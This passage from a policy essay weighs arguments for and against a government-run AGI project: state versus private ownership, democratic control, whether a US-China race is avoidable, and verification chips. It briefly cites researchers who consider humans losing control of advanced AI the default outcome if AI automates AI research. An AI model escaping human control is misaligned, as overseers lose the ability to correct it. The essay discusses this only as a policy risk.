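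Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute rejects even partial state ownership. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, whereas officials protect the companies they already know. In the 1970s, the economist Alfred Kahn took over the agency that set American airline routes and fares. He concluded that airlines had captured it so completely that Congress should abolish it. More recently, the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. Thierer fears that officials with similar influence over an AI company would want a say in what its chatbot tells people about politics.

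That is a serious danger for the models that millions of people use. His essay does much less to answer the Harrises' worries about theft or uncontrollable AI, and competition alone won't solve either problem. A company that spends an extra year on security may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

Ackerman wants the state to own the AI companies, but a secret project under the Pentagon would not satisfy him. His case for expropriation is really a case for democratic control, which requires an elected body or a civilian agency that can overrule the generals. Without one, the public would still have no say in what the AI does.

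### Facts, values and the race

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. The Harrises say the race has already begun and cite a Chinese plan of January 2025 to put 1 trillion yuan, about $137 billion, into AI infrastructure. Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet bent on racing to superintelligence. The plan is weak evidence for a crash program, because American cloud companies were spending more than twice as much in a single year. Beijing's pressure on its companies to avoid Nvidia's chips also better fits the view of Rendall and colleagues.

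People also disagree about whether inspections can work and how likely humans are to lose control of advanced AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think losing control is the default if AI takes over AI research at full speed, while Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is. The size of this risk matters a great deal to Hastings-Woodhouse's project, which should give up the race if the risk turns out to be high.

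Better evidence would not settle every disagreement about a government-run project, because people also differ in their values. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly thought a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere was the most that anyone should accept, and said he would rather live under the Nazis than risk ending humanity. An official who considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction would accept far more risk, and could make the opposite choice even if the two agreed on every probability. Thierer and Ackerman might likewise agree about how a state-owned AI company would behave but disagree about whether private owners deserve their profits.

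Several arguments for a project also assume that nobody can prevent a race:

| Argument | Does it need an unavoidable race? |
|---|---|
| The United States must get AGI first | Yes. If both countries could reliably hold back, being first would matter much less |
| A project could spend its lead on safety | Mostly. An agreement to slow down would give everyone more time |
| Private labs can't stop theft | No, though a race makes it more urgent |
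| Elected officials should command superintelligence | No. Someone has to command it even if only one country builds it |
| Competition or public ownership is better | No. These arguments also apply in peacetime |

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Leonard Dung, one of the colleagues, also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and the paper with Rendall, so these three arguments that the race is avoidable are not independent of one another.

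The Harrises found no national-security professional who took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, partly because Russia had broken a treaty on medium-range missiles. Distrust can make a race unavoidable even if both sides would prefer to stop. But the Harrises want the United States to develop chips that could prove what a data center is doing, so that an agreement would not depend on trust. In 2025 they thought such chips were years away. If engineers build them sooner, the case for racing becomes much weaker, but it will be no easier to decide who should command a superintelligence.
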